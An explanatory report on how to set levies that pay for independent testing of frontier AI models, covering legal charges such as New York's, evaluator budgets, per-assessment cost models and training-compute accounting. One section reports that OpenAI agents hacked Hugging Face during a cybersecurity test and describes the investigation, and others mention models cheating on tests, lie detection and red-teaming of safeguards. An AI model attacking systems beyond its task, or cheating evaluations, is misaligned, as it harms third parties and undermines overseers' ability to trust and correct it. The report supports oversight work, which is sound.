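# Calibrating levies to finance independent frontier AI evaluation

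## What is an AI evaluation levy, and what must be decided to set one?

An AI evaluation levy is a compulsory charge on companies that develop frontier models, used to pay for independent testing of those models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and several laws define them by the amount of computation used in training. The closest existing example is a charge in a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it will fund an oversight office rather than a testing programme.

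A levy of this kind recovers the cost of one service from the companies that make it necessary, whereas a tax raises money for general purposes. For example, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, would require AI companies to issue new shares to the Treasury until it held half of each company. The income would fund payments and services for the public.

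### Who tests frontier models, and who pays

An evaluation of a frontier model tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers may check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developer's safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Developers run many of these tests themselves. An evaluation is independent when a separate body, the evaluator, carries it out and reaches its own findings. One round of independent evaluation, covering a single model or a whole developer, is called an assessment. Some evaluators are private, such as the nonprofit METR, and some are public, such as the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute.

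The developer usually decides whether private evaluators assess its models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, explain that a developer either agrees to let an evaluator in or commissions and pays for an assessment. The developer controls the terms in both cases, and the paper cites reports of developers who restricted access to details of the model or allowed very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and in October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had it. Embedding may well solve the access problem, but it doesn't change who picks the evaluator. Philanthropy provides some funding, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider it too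 unpredictable and too small to support the field.

An evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates has a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business, a worry that is old in finance. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if one did not give them the top grade. Koivula and Tlaie use the case of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. These cases are evidence that the incentive has led to leniency elsewhere, even under professional rules much more settled than those for AI evaluators, but not that any AI evaluator has softened a finding.

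Both proposals would place a fund between developers and evaluators. Developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The proposals differ on whether payment should be compulsory, and only the compulsory version is a levy. Koivula and Tlaie want the leading companies to pool money through an independent nonprofit, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supplying the first capital. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that compels payment, because a voluntary fund lasts only while companies are willing to contribute.

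Legislatures have started to require independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that obliges large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California has set up a system for approving evaluators but does not oblige anyone to use them. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. Requiring an assessment does not by itself settle how to fund it. The conflict of interest returns if developers may hire the evaluator directly, and if the money has to pass through a fund, somebody must write the formula for the charge.

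### How developers use computation

Most of the candidate formulas depend on how a developer builds and runs a model, so four terms need defining. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored highly. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, such as a reply to a customer's question.

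Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. New York's definition of a frontier model starts above 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### Five decisions and one identity

Anyone who designs a levy has to decide who pays, what quantity the charge falls on (the base), how much to charge per unit of that quantity (the rate), below what size a company owes nothing (the threshold), and how the rate will change over time. The money that comes in, the yield, follows from two of these:

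yield = base × rate

Koivula and Tlaie give an example, although their contributions would be voluntary. The payers are the top AI companies. The base is each company's capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, which they put at $19 billion to $100 billion for the largest firms. The rate is 0.05%, so each company would contribute between $9.5 million and $50 million. They note that this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. That comparison is useful for checking whether companies could bear the sum, but not for estimating what testing costs.

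They specify no threshold beyond the word "top" and no procedure for revising the rate, because they want the fund to grow automatically with the pace of development. But if a company doubles its spending on data centres, its contribution doubles even if its models are no harder to test. And if spending falls in a year when models become more dangerous, the fund shrinks even though evaluators need the money.

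The identity also works in the other direction. A legislature can start from the cost of the work, treat that as the yield, and let the rate fall out by division. Each company then pays

charge = total cost × (company's base ÷ sum of all companies' bases)

and the quantity in the brackets is the apportionment key, the rule that divides a fixed total among the payers. This is the usual shape of cost recovery, in which charges cover the cost of a service and no more.

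When a company avoids part of the levy, a fixed rate leaves the evaluation fund with less money, while apportionment raises the rate for everyone still paying. Suppose evaluation costs $20 million and the combined base is 100 units, so the rate is $200,000 a unit. One company then restructures to move 20 units out of the base. Under a fixed rate, the fund loses $4 million and pays for less testing. Under apportionment, the fund still collects $20 million, but the rate on the remaining 80 units rises to $250,000, and the company's competitors make up most or all of the difference. Apportionment therefore protects the evaluators' budget, at least while enough payers remain, but it doesn't resolve the question of fairness.

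### What makes a good base

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published a design guide for federal user fees in 2008. The guide's four criteria are equity, efficiency, revenue adequacy and administrative burden. They apply fairly well to an AI levy, though not perfectly.

Equity is the hardest principle to apply to an evaluation levy. Under the guide, a fair share can mean either that those who benefit from a service pay for it or that those who can best afford it pay more. The first idea fits poorly because frontier developers did not ask for the assessment and much of the benefit goes to the public. Kalkar and colleagues therefore justify the charge on the ground that developers introduce the risk and profit from the product. They also draw on an argument from the economics of safety regulation that a company engaged in a risky activity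 knows more about the risk than outsiders do but may still invest too little in understanding it. On that view, a fair base rises with the amount of testing a company makes necessary. A levy based on ability to pay would use a different base, such as revenue, which can rank the same companies in the opposite order.

For an ordinary fee, efficiency means that people who pay for a service have a reason not to waste it. A developer that pays for every assessment also has a reason to seek fewer assessments. That is useful if it cuts duplicate work, but a problem if fewer models are evaluated as a result.

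Revenue adequacy means that the levy should raise enough to cover the intended share of the cost, both over the years and through short-term swings. Administrative burden includes what the government spends on collecting and enforcing the levy and what companies spend on complying with it. This burden is lower when the levy is based on a figure that already appears in audited accounts than when it is based on one that only the developer's own engineers can measure, which would require inspectors.

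An AI levy needs a fifth test, resistance to avoidance. Park visitors can do little to avoid an entry fee except stay at home. Frontier developers have more ways to avoid a levy, since they are few and technically skilled, and they decide how to train a model, which subsidiary sells it and what counts as a new version. Avoidance does damage when it shrinks the levy base without reducing the need for testing.

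No base does well on all five. An equal charge on every company above a threshold is simple to administer and hard for those companies to reduce, but it charges a developer with one model as much as a developer with ten. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would have separate accounts for assessments, a reserve for retests and incidents, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The cost of assessments rises with the number and difficulty of models, while much of the rest is needed whether developers release two models in a year or twenty. That is an argument for a two-part fee, with an annual charge for the shared costs and a further charge for each piece of work. Kalkar and colleagues lean that way too, suggesting a sliding scale that accounts for expected workload.

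### New York's charge

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's and Illinois's laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", a class that now depends on a company's revenue as well as the compute used for its models.

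Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the charge that subsection 4 creates. The Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, bills these developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect operating expenses of administering the Act. After notice and a hearing, the department's AI office can order a company that has not paid to pay an amount equal to what it owes.

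Those expenses are the costs of running the office. The Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an assessment of any model. The office receives and reviews incident reports, keeps a public list of developers and writes an annual report. It is also new. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, and had opened registration for developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

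Testing may come from another source. In November Governor Hochul announced a state centre that will independently test frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Subsection 4 would cover the centre's costs only if its testing counted as administering the Act's obligations, which seems a strained reading of the wording.

The New York charge settles all of the five decisions except the base. The payers and the threshold are clear, and the yield equals the office's costs, so the rate adjusts as those costs change. The charge is "pro rata", meaning in proportion, but section 1428 contains no apportionment key to determine each payer's share. Section 1429 allows the office to make rules, so the department can supply a key without new legislation.

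DFS has long experience of dividing its costs and uses more than one method. The general charging statute, the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), requires each insurer to pay in proportion to the premiums it wrote or received in the state. For banks and virtual currency firms, the statute specifies only "just and reasonable" proportions, which the head of the department works out.

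The virtual currency formula is the most instructive for AI because DFS had to invent it for a young industry. Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) describes its two components. The supervisory component covers the extra work that larger and more complex firms cause. DFS sorts firms into small, medium and large tiers and assigns them 5%, 15% and 30% of total supervisory hours, respectively. The regulatory component divides the remaining operating cost equally among all licensees. According to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*, DFS sorts firms by the value of the virtual currency they hold for customers and the number of their New York transactions in the previous year. DFS can also bill a firm separately for an examination or investigation that concerns only that firm.

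Under the rule in Justia's *Billing and Assessment Process*, firms receive four quarterly bills, each about a quarter of the expected annual amount, and then a final bill that adjusts the total to match the actual cost. DFS reviews the tiers every year. The department began licensing these firms under a 2015 regulation, but the legislature did not give it power to charge them until 2022, and the formula followed in April 2023.

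A developer's bill under the RAISE Act could vary widely with the key used to divide the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office costs $10 million a year and three developers qualify. Their revenues are $270 billion, $27 billion and $3 billion, and they released two, five and three models in the past year. An equal split charges each of them about $3.3 million. A key based on revenue charges them $9 million, $900,000 and $100,000. One based on releases charges them $2 million, $5 million and $3 million. The smallest company's bill is more than thirty times higher under an equal split than under the revenue key.

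## What does independent evaluation cost, and what makes the cost change?

If a levy divides a fixed total among developers, someone has to estimate that total first. Based on published budgets, a public institute that tests frontier models and does its own research costs roughly $100 million a year, while the nonprofit METR ran on less than a tenth of that in 2024. Figures for the cost of testing a single model are much harder to find.

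### What evaluators spend

The UK's AI Security Institute has the clearest budget. Its funding department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, half the value of the four-year plan, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the addition at $161 million, and at that exchange rate £60 million is about $80 million. If the institute spends the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will be about £100 million, or $134 million, a year. That budget also covers research and technical standards, and neither announcement gives a separate figure for testing.

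The American figure is only a proposal. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. CAISI is the part of the Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill later that month to put the center into law. Authorising a sum only permits Congress to spend it, so the $100 million reflects what the drafters thought the center should have, not what it spends now. The draft also gives CAISI work that has little to do with testing, such as licensing private auditors and supporting tools to detect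 synthetic content.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR has grown since, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is more than eight times its 2024 spending, though donors' commitments can cover several years.

METR's spending probably understates what its work costs. The organisation takes no money from AI companies, but acknowledges using significant free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge outside users for each one. A levy meant to make evaluators independent would have to cover the cost of these tokens too.

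### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

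The team spent the credits largely on reading. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Three people could not read all of this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. They warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). The analysis also ran on a model from the same family as some of the attackers (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

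The tokens cost far more than the labor. METR's best-paid employee earned about $244,000 in 2024. At that salary, three people working for the four weeks from the first visit in late July to publication would cost about $56,000, or one-seventh of the value of the tokens. Even if pay has doubled since 2024, the tokens cost more than three times as much as the labor.

That seems to conflict with Khan (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argued that computing power would limit CAISI, on $100 million a year, less than the scarcity of experts, whom industry can pay more, and the expense of setting up classified computing facilities. Evaluators run models, which costs less than training them. Both views can be right, because tokens can be most of the cost of one investigation but a much smaller share of an agency's costs. Fifty inquiries as large as METR's would use $20 million of tokens,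 a fifth of the proposed budget. But Khan's argument would be weaker if every assessment came to involve thousands of long transcripts.

Free tokens also leave the developer some control over how much testing an evaluator can do. Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI's unusually high rate limits with letting them analyse so much material quickly, but another developer could set lower ones. A levy fund could buy the tokens at the normal price, though much of the money would then go back to the company under investigation. It would probably be simpler for the law to require developers to supply free tokens as part of giving access, and for the levy to pay for everything else.

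### Fixed costs and the cost of each assessment

A simple equation separates the costs that depend on the number of assessments from those that don't:

C = F + v × n

C is the total annual cost. F is the shared cost of permanent staff, secure facilities and test development. n is the number of assessments, and v is the extra cost of each one, including tokens, outside experts and the time to write up the findings. The budgets above give only C. If an evaluator published its total spending and number of assessments for several years, outsiders could estimate F and v.

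For automated tests, v depends mainly on how much text the model produces:

cost of a run = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and five million tokens per attempt. At $5 per million tokens, running it costs $25,000. If the next version has tasks that need ten times as many tokens, the cost rises to $250,000 unless the token price falls. Evaluators must also pay to examine the transcripts, because they cannot tell from a score alone whether a model cheated.

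Longer tasks also raise F, because evaluators often pay skilled people to attempt tasks to judge how hard they are. If three people at $100 an hour attempt each of 100 tasks, the bill is $30,000 when every task takes an hour and $1.2 million when every task takes a 40-hour working week. This is a shared cost because the evaluator can use the results for many models.

Tests also have to be replaced once they saturate, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly and scores no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The yearly cost of a test is the cost of building it divided by the number of years it stays useful. A $2 million test costs $1 million a year if it lasts two years, but $4 million a year if it lasts six months. Faster progress in AI therefore raises F even if developers release no more models than before.

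There are few real figures for the cost of building and running tests. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists grants it has received in *Funders*. They include $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath, a test made of very hard mathematics problems, and $600,000 in July 2026 for computing. Both grants came from one donor and may not cover the whole cost of the work, and the computing grant may be spread across many projects.

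Tests that need people are harder still to price. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards, and the cost depends on their fees and on how long they persist. A human uplift trial measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or a harmless task that stands in for it. One group works with the model and another without it, and the testers compare the results. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

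people per group ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, a measure of how widely they vary, and d is the smallest average difference the testers want to detect. The trial needs about 64 people per group to detect a difference half as large as s, and about 256 to detect one a quarter as large. Halving the smallest detectable difference quadruples the number of participants needed, which raises the cost of recruitment and supervision. None of the budgets above lists the cost of such a trial or of a red-teaming exercise. This is a serious gap because these may be among the most expensive parts of a thorough assessment.

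### How access changes the bill

An assessment costs more when it goes deeper into a company, because interviews, visits and secure handling of secrets all take staff time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the next level, they use more confidential information and examine the whole company's safety and security. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. A legislature that moves developers up one level should expect v to rise, but any estimate of the cost of the two highest levels would be a guess because they are not yet feasible.

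Better access can also save money. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three auditing tasks to find out when access to a model's internals, more data and more computing power can replace one another. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could use and its size, which represented computing power.

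In their first task, Goyal and colleagues tested an audit that estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small models for it, each of which sorted cases into two classes. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the model's outputs, which an outsider can already see.

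They then tested whether a probe could catch a developer that cheated the auditor by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, probes given only the model's final answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing they used. The probes improved only when given the model's raw scores and internal layers. An evaluator with access only to final answers could spend the whole levy on extra queries and still do no better than guessing whether the developer had cheated in this way.

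Lie detection in four large language models fell between these cases. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with both the larger sample and the internal layer they reached 0.98. At an invented price of $10 to produce and label each transcript, the data for the 0.92 score would cost $1,000, compared with $30,000 for the 0.90 score. For Mistral's model, unlike the other three, more data could make up for the missing access.

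These results can't be converted directly into dollars. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and probe size is a poor proxy for the price of running long agent tests. The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies, falling from 0.99 to 0.67 on average even with full access and the most data, and extra data sometimes made them worse. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a developer's decision about access can change how much an evaluator has to spend, and that for some questions no amount of spending can make up for being refused access. There is a case for billing a developer separately when its restrictions cause extra work, as New York can already do with virtual currency firms.

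### How many assessments a year?

The remaining term, n, depends on whether the law ties assessments to the calendar or to releases. The table counts two developers' main releases, which are new general-purpose models and upgrades to them. It counts models launched together as one release and leaves out smaller, specialised or premium versions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
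| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo) | 3 (GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1) | 6 (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 3 (Claude, Claude 2, Claude 2.1) | 3 (Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October upgrade) | 5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5) |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The total barely changed in 2024 and then almost doubled. The year 2026 is not over, but the pace doesn't seem to have slowed. OpenAI ended 2025 with GPT-5.2 and was running GPT-5.6 Sol by the time of the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, which METR evaluated before its release in September. Version numbers are only a rough guide to the pace, since companies can skip them.

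The count also depends on what qualifies as a release. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, brought out updated previews in May and June, and made the model generally available later in June. If each release carried a fee, Google could owe one fee or four.

A schedule fixed by law, such as the annual audits in Illinois or the six-monthly assessments in the FRONTIER Act, makes n predictable. The federal bill reserves its full assessment for "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that a lower tier faces a lighter check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending would need an auditor to certify that they follow their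 own published safety framework, but the auditor would not judge in detail whether the framework is good enough. The two kinds of assessment would have different values of v, so a levy that charged the same for both would overcharge the smaller companies.

In the blueprint that Khan analysed, OpenAI proposes annual audits of large developers, plus CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before public release. The blueprint would set thresholds for which later versions need another evaluation, so the number of evaluations, n, would rise with the pace of releases, but not every release would add one.

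Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If all five released models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic did on average in 2025, assessing every release would mean about 28 assessments a year. The next table shows what each schedule would cost if the shared cost were $50 million a year, an invented figure.

| Schedule | Assessments a year | Total if each costs $1 million | Total if each costs $3 million |
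|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 5 | $55 million | $65 million |
| Every six months | 10 | $60 million | $80 million |
| Every release | 28 | $78 million | $134 million |

When assessments are cheap, the choice of schedule changes the total cost only modestly, because most of the money goes on shared costs, meaning the staff and facilities that the evaluator needs anyway. The schedule matters much more when each assessment costs $3 million. Shared costs then make up over three-quarters of the total under an annual schedule, but less than two-fifths if every release needs an assessment. A levy that raises a fixed amount would suit the annual schedule reasonably well. Under the release schedule, it would fall short in a year with many releases unless the fund held a reserve or could revise its rates.

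Auditing on a fixed schedule is cheaper partly because it misses changes made between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. They recommend continuous automated monitoring, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and deep periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance. The House draft of June 2026 partly addressed this by letting CAISI's director request extra audits between the six-monthly ones.

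Some of the most important work follows neither schedule. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of catastrophic risk that covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, released or not. The Hugging Face inquiry began with an incident during testing. If n counted only releases, it would have left out both, and a fund budgeted on that basis would have set aside no money for them.

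If the levy raises too little, some models could be released without an independent test. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even if CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to meet it. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests either funding CAISI to keep pace or giving it a limited extension. The blueprint's rule would also give developers a reason to prefer a levy that raised too little, since they would pay less and face fewer completed evaluations.

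## Can the levy be charged on training compute?

Training compute is a workable way to divide a fixed cost among developers, but a fixed charge per FLOP would soon raise many times what evaluators need. The compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and the cost of testing them very probably grows more slowly.

### The case for compute

Before training a model, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU's AI Act relies on this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the Act's threshold. A levy on the same estimate could raise money months before release, while the evaluator is still hiring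 specialists and preparing tests.

Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute and capability are therefore linked, but much too loosely to calculate a levy from test scores.

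Several laws already define frontier models by compute, so a legislature would not need a new measure. But those laws use compute only to determine whether a model is above a threshold, and a levy would have to be calculated from the actual amount. New York's disclosure statement must identify a developer's owners and contacts. The statute doesn't require it to include compute, although the state's AI office could ask for it. The EU comes closer to collecting what a levy would require, because developers that notify the Commission must report their compute estimate to two significant figures.

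### Two ways to count it

An engineer can work out training compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for every token. In training, it does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same total.

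The formula can greatly overstate compute for models that aren't dense, which send each token through only part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, counting all of them makes the answer ten times too high. Repeated data can lead to an undercount. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. Counting the data only once would make the total 164 times too low.

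The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos took the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. Each chip has a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the total is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

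Every figure in that calculation is an outsider's assumption. The peak speed is for arithmetic on low-precision 8-bit numbers. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the same chip, about half as much, which would roughly halve the total. The Commission's examples also assume 50% utilisation instead of 40%, which would raise the total by a quarter. A developer can settle these questions from its own records, but it still has to make adjustments. For instance, chips sometimes repeat a calculation to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, but a simple count of chip activity would include it.

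The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is acceptable for a threshold, since most models are well above or below it. Under a levy, developers could use the margin to pay less. A developer whose true total is 10 units could report 7.7, because 30% of 7.7 is 2.3, and cut its bill by 23% while staying within the permitted range. The guidelines ask for the developer's best judgement, which ought to rule out deliberately choosing the low end, but an inspector would find it hard to prove that a developer had done so.

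### What the laws count

The American definitions are nearly identical. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both count later modifications as well as the original training run (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The New York State Senate text names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The text of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 has almost the same rule (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026). Its threshold appears as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations, but the drafters evidently meant 10^26.

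| Law | Threshold | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The legislature; the AI office can recommend updates |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The European Commission |

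The EU's threshold is ten times lower. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to make private synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

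When counting training compute, developers may leave out failed experiments and the training of separate reward models or of a parent model used in distillation. They may also leave out safety evaluations. A levy should exclude these evaluations too, because otherwise a developer would pay more for testing its own model thoroughly.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. When the European Commission wrote the rule, it acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice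 can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Counting compute cumulatively works for a threshold but would need changing for a levy. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP one year and adds 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning the next. The cumulative total is then 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and a levy on that figure would charge for the original run a second time. Charging only for compute added during the year avoids this, but the developer would then owe ten times as much in the first year as in the second, even if both versions needed a full assessment.

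The EU has faced calls to revise its threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), since updated, explains that EU legislators amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with late technical standards and other delays. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on regulating AI after training, still lists the 10^25 threshold as in force.

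California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions before January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a review of its threshold at least every two years.

### Why a fixed rate collects too much

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Testing costs depend on staff, the number of assessments and the length of the tasks, none of which has to grow at the same rate as training compute.

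Suppose five developers each train one model with 10^27 FLOP this year, and independent evaluation costs $60 million in total. A levy of $12 million per 10^27 FLOP covers this exactly. The table shows what happens if the levy rate stays the same while compute follows Epoch AI's trend. The two rates of cost growth are invented, and the higher one is meant to be generous.

| Year | Money collected | Cost if it rises 30% a year | Cost if it doubles every year |
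|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 1 year later | $300 million | $78 million | $120 million |
| 2 years later | $1.5 billion | $101 million | $240 million |
| 3 years later | $7.5 billion | $132 million | $480 million |

Even if costs doubled every year, the levy would collect more than fifteen times the amount needed by the third year. To prevent this, a regulator would have to cut the rate by 60% every year. A review every two years, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be too slow because compute would grow 25-fold between reviews.

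Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It estimated that they would reach nine months around 2027, the length beyond which runs probably stop making economic sense. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing replaces the lost growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. A more pessimistic guess is 2.5-fold, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing. At that rate, the levy would collect about $940 million in the third year, still nearly twice the cost in the table's last column.

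A levy per FLOP would also take a growing share of what developers spend on training, because the price of computation falls as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that training compute rises fivefold a year while training costs rise 3.5-fold. At a constant rate per FLOP, the levy would grow by about 43% a year relative to training costs.

A fixed threshold causes a related problem, because more and more models pass it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast is 18 months old and very uncertain. For 2027, its slow scenario gives about 10 models and its fast scenario about 80. It covers only notable models and counts each new training run once, however many versions the developer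 builds on it. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it.

Most newcomers would pay little. When the largest training run reaches 10^28 FLOP, a developer whose model used just over 10^26 would owe about 1% as much, but the regulator would still have to check its compute figure. New York's additional requirement of $500 million in revenue would exclude many of these developers, and a compute levy would probably need a similar threshold.

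Apportionment prevents runaway growth because the total is fixed, however large training runs become. But a developer that uses five times more compute than another still pays five times more, even though its model is unlikely to need five times more testing.

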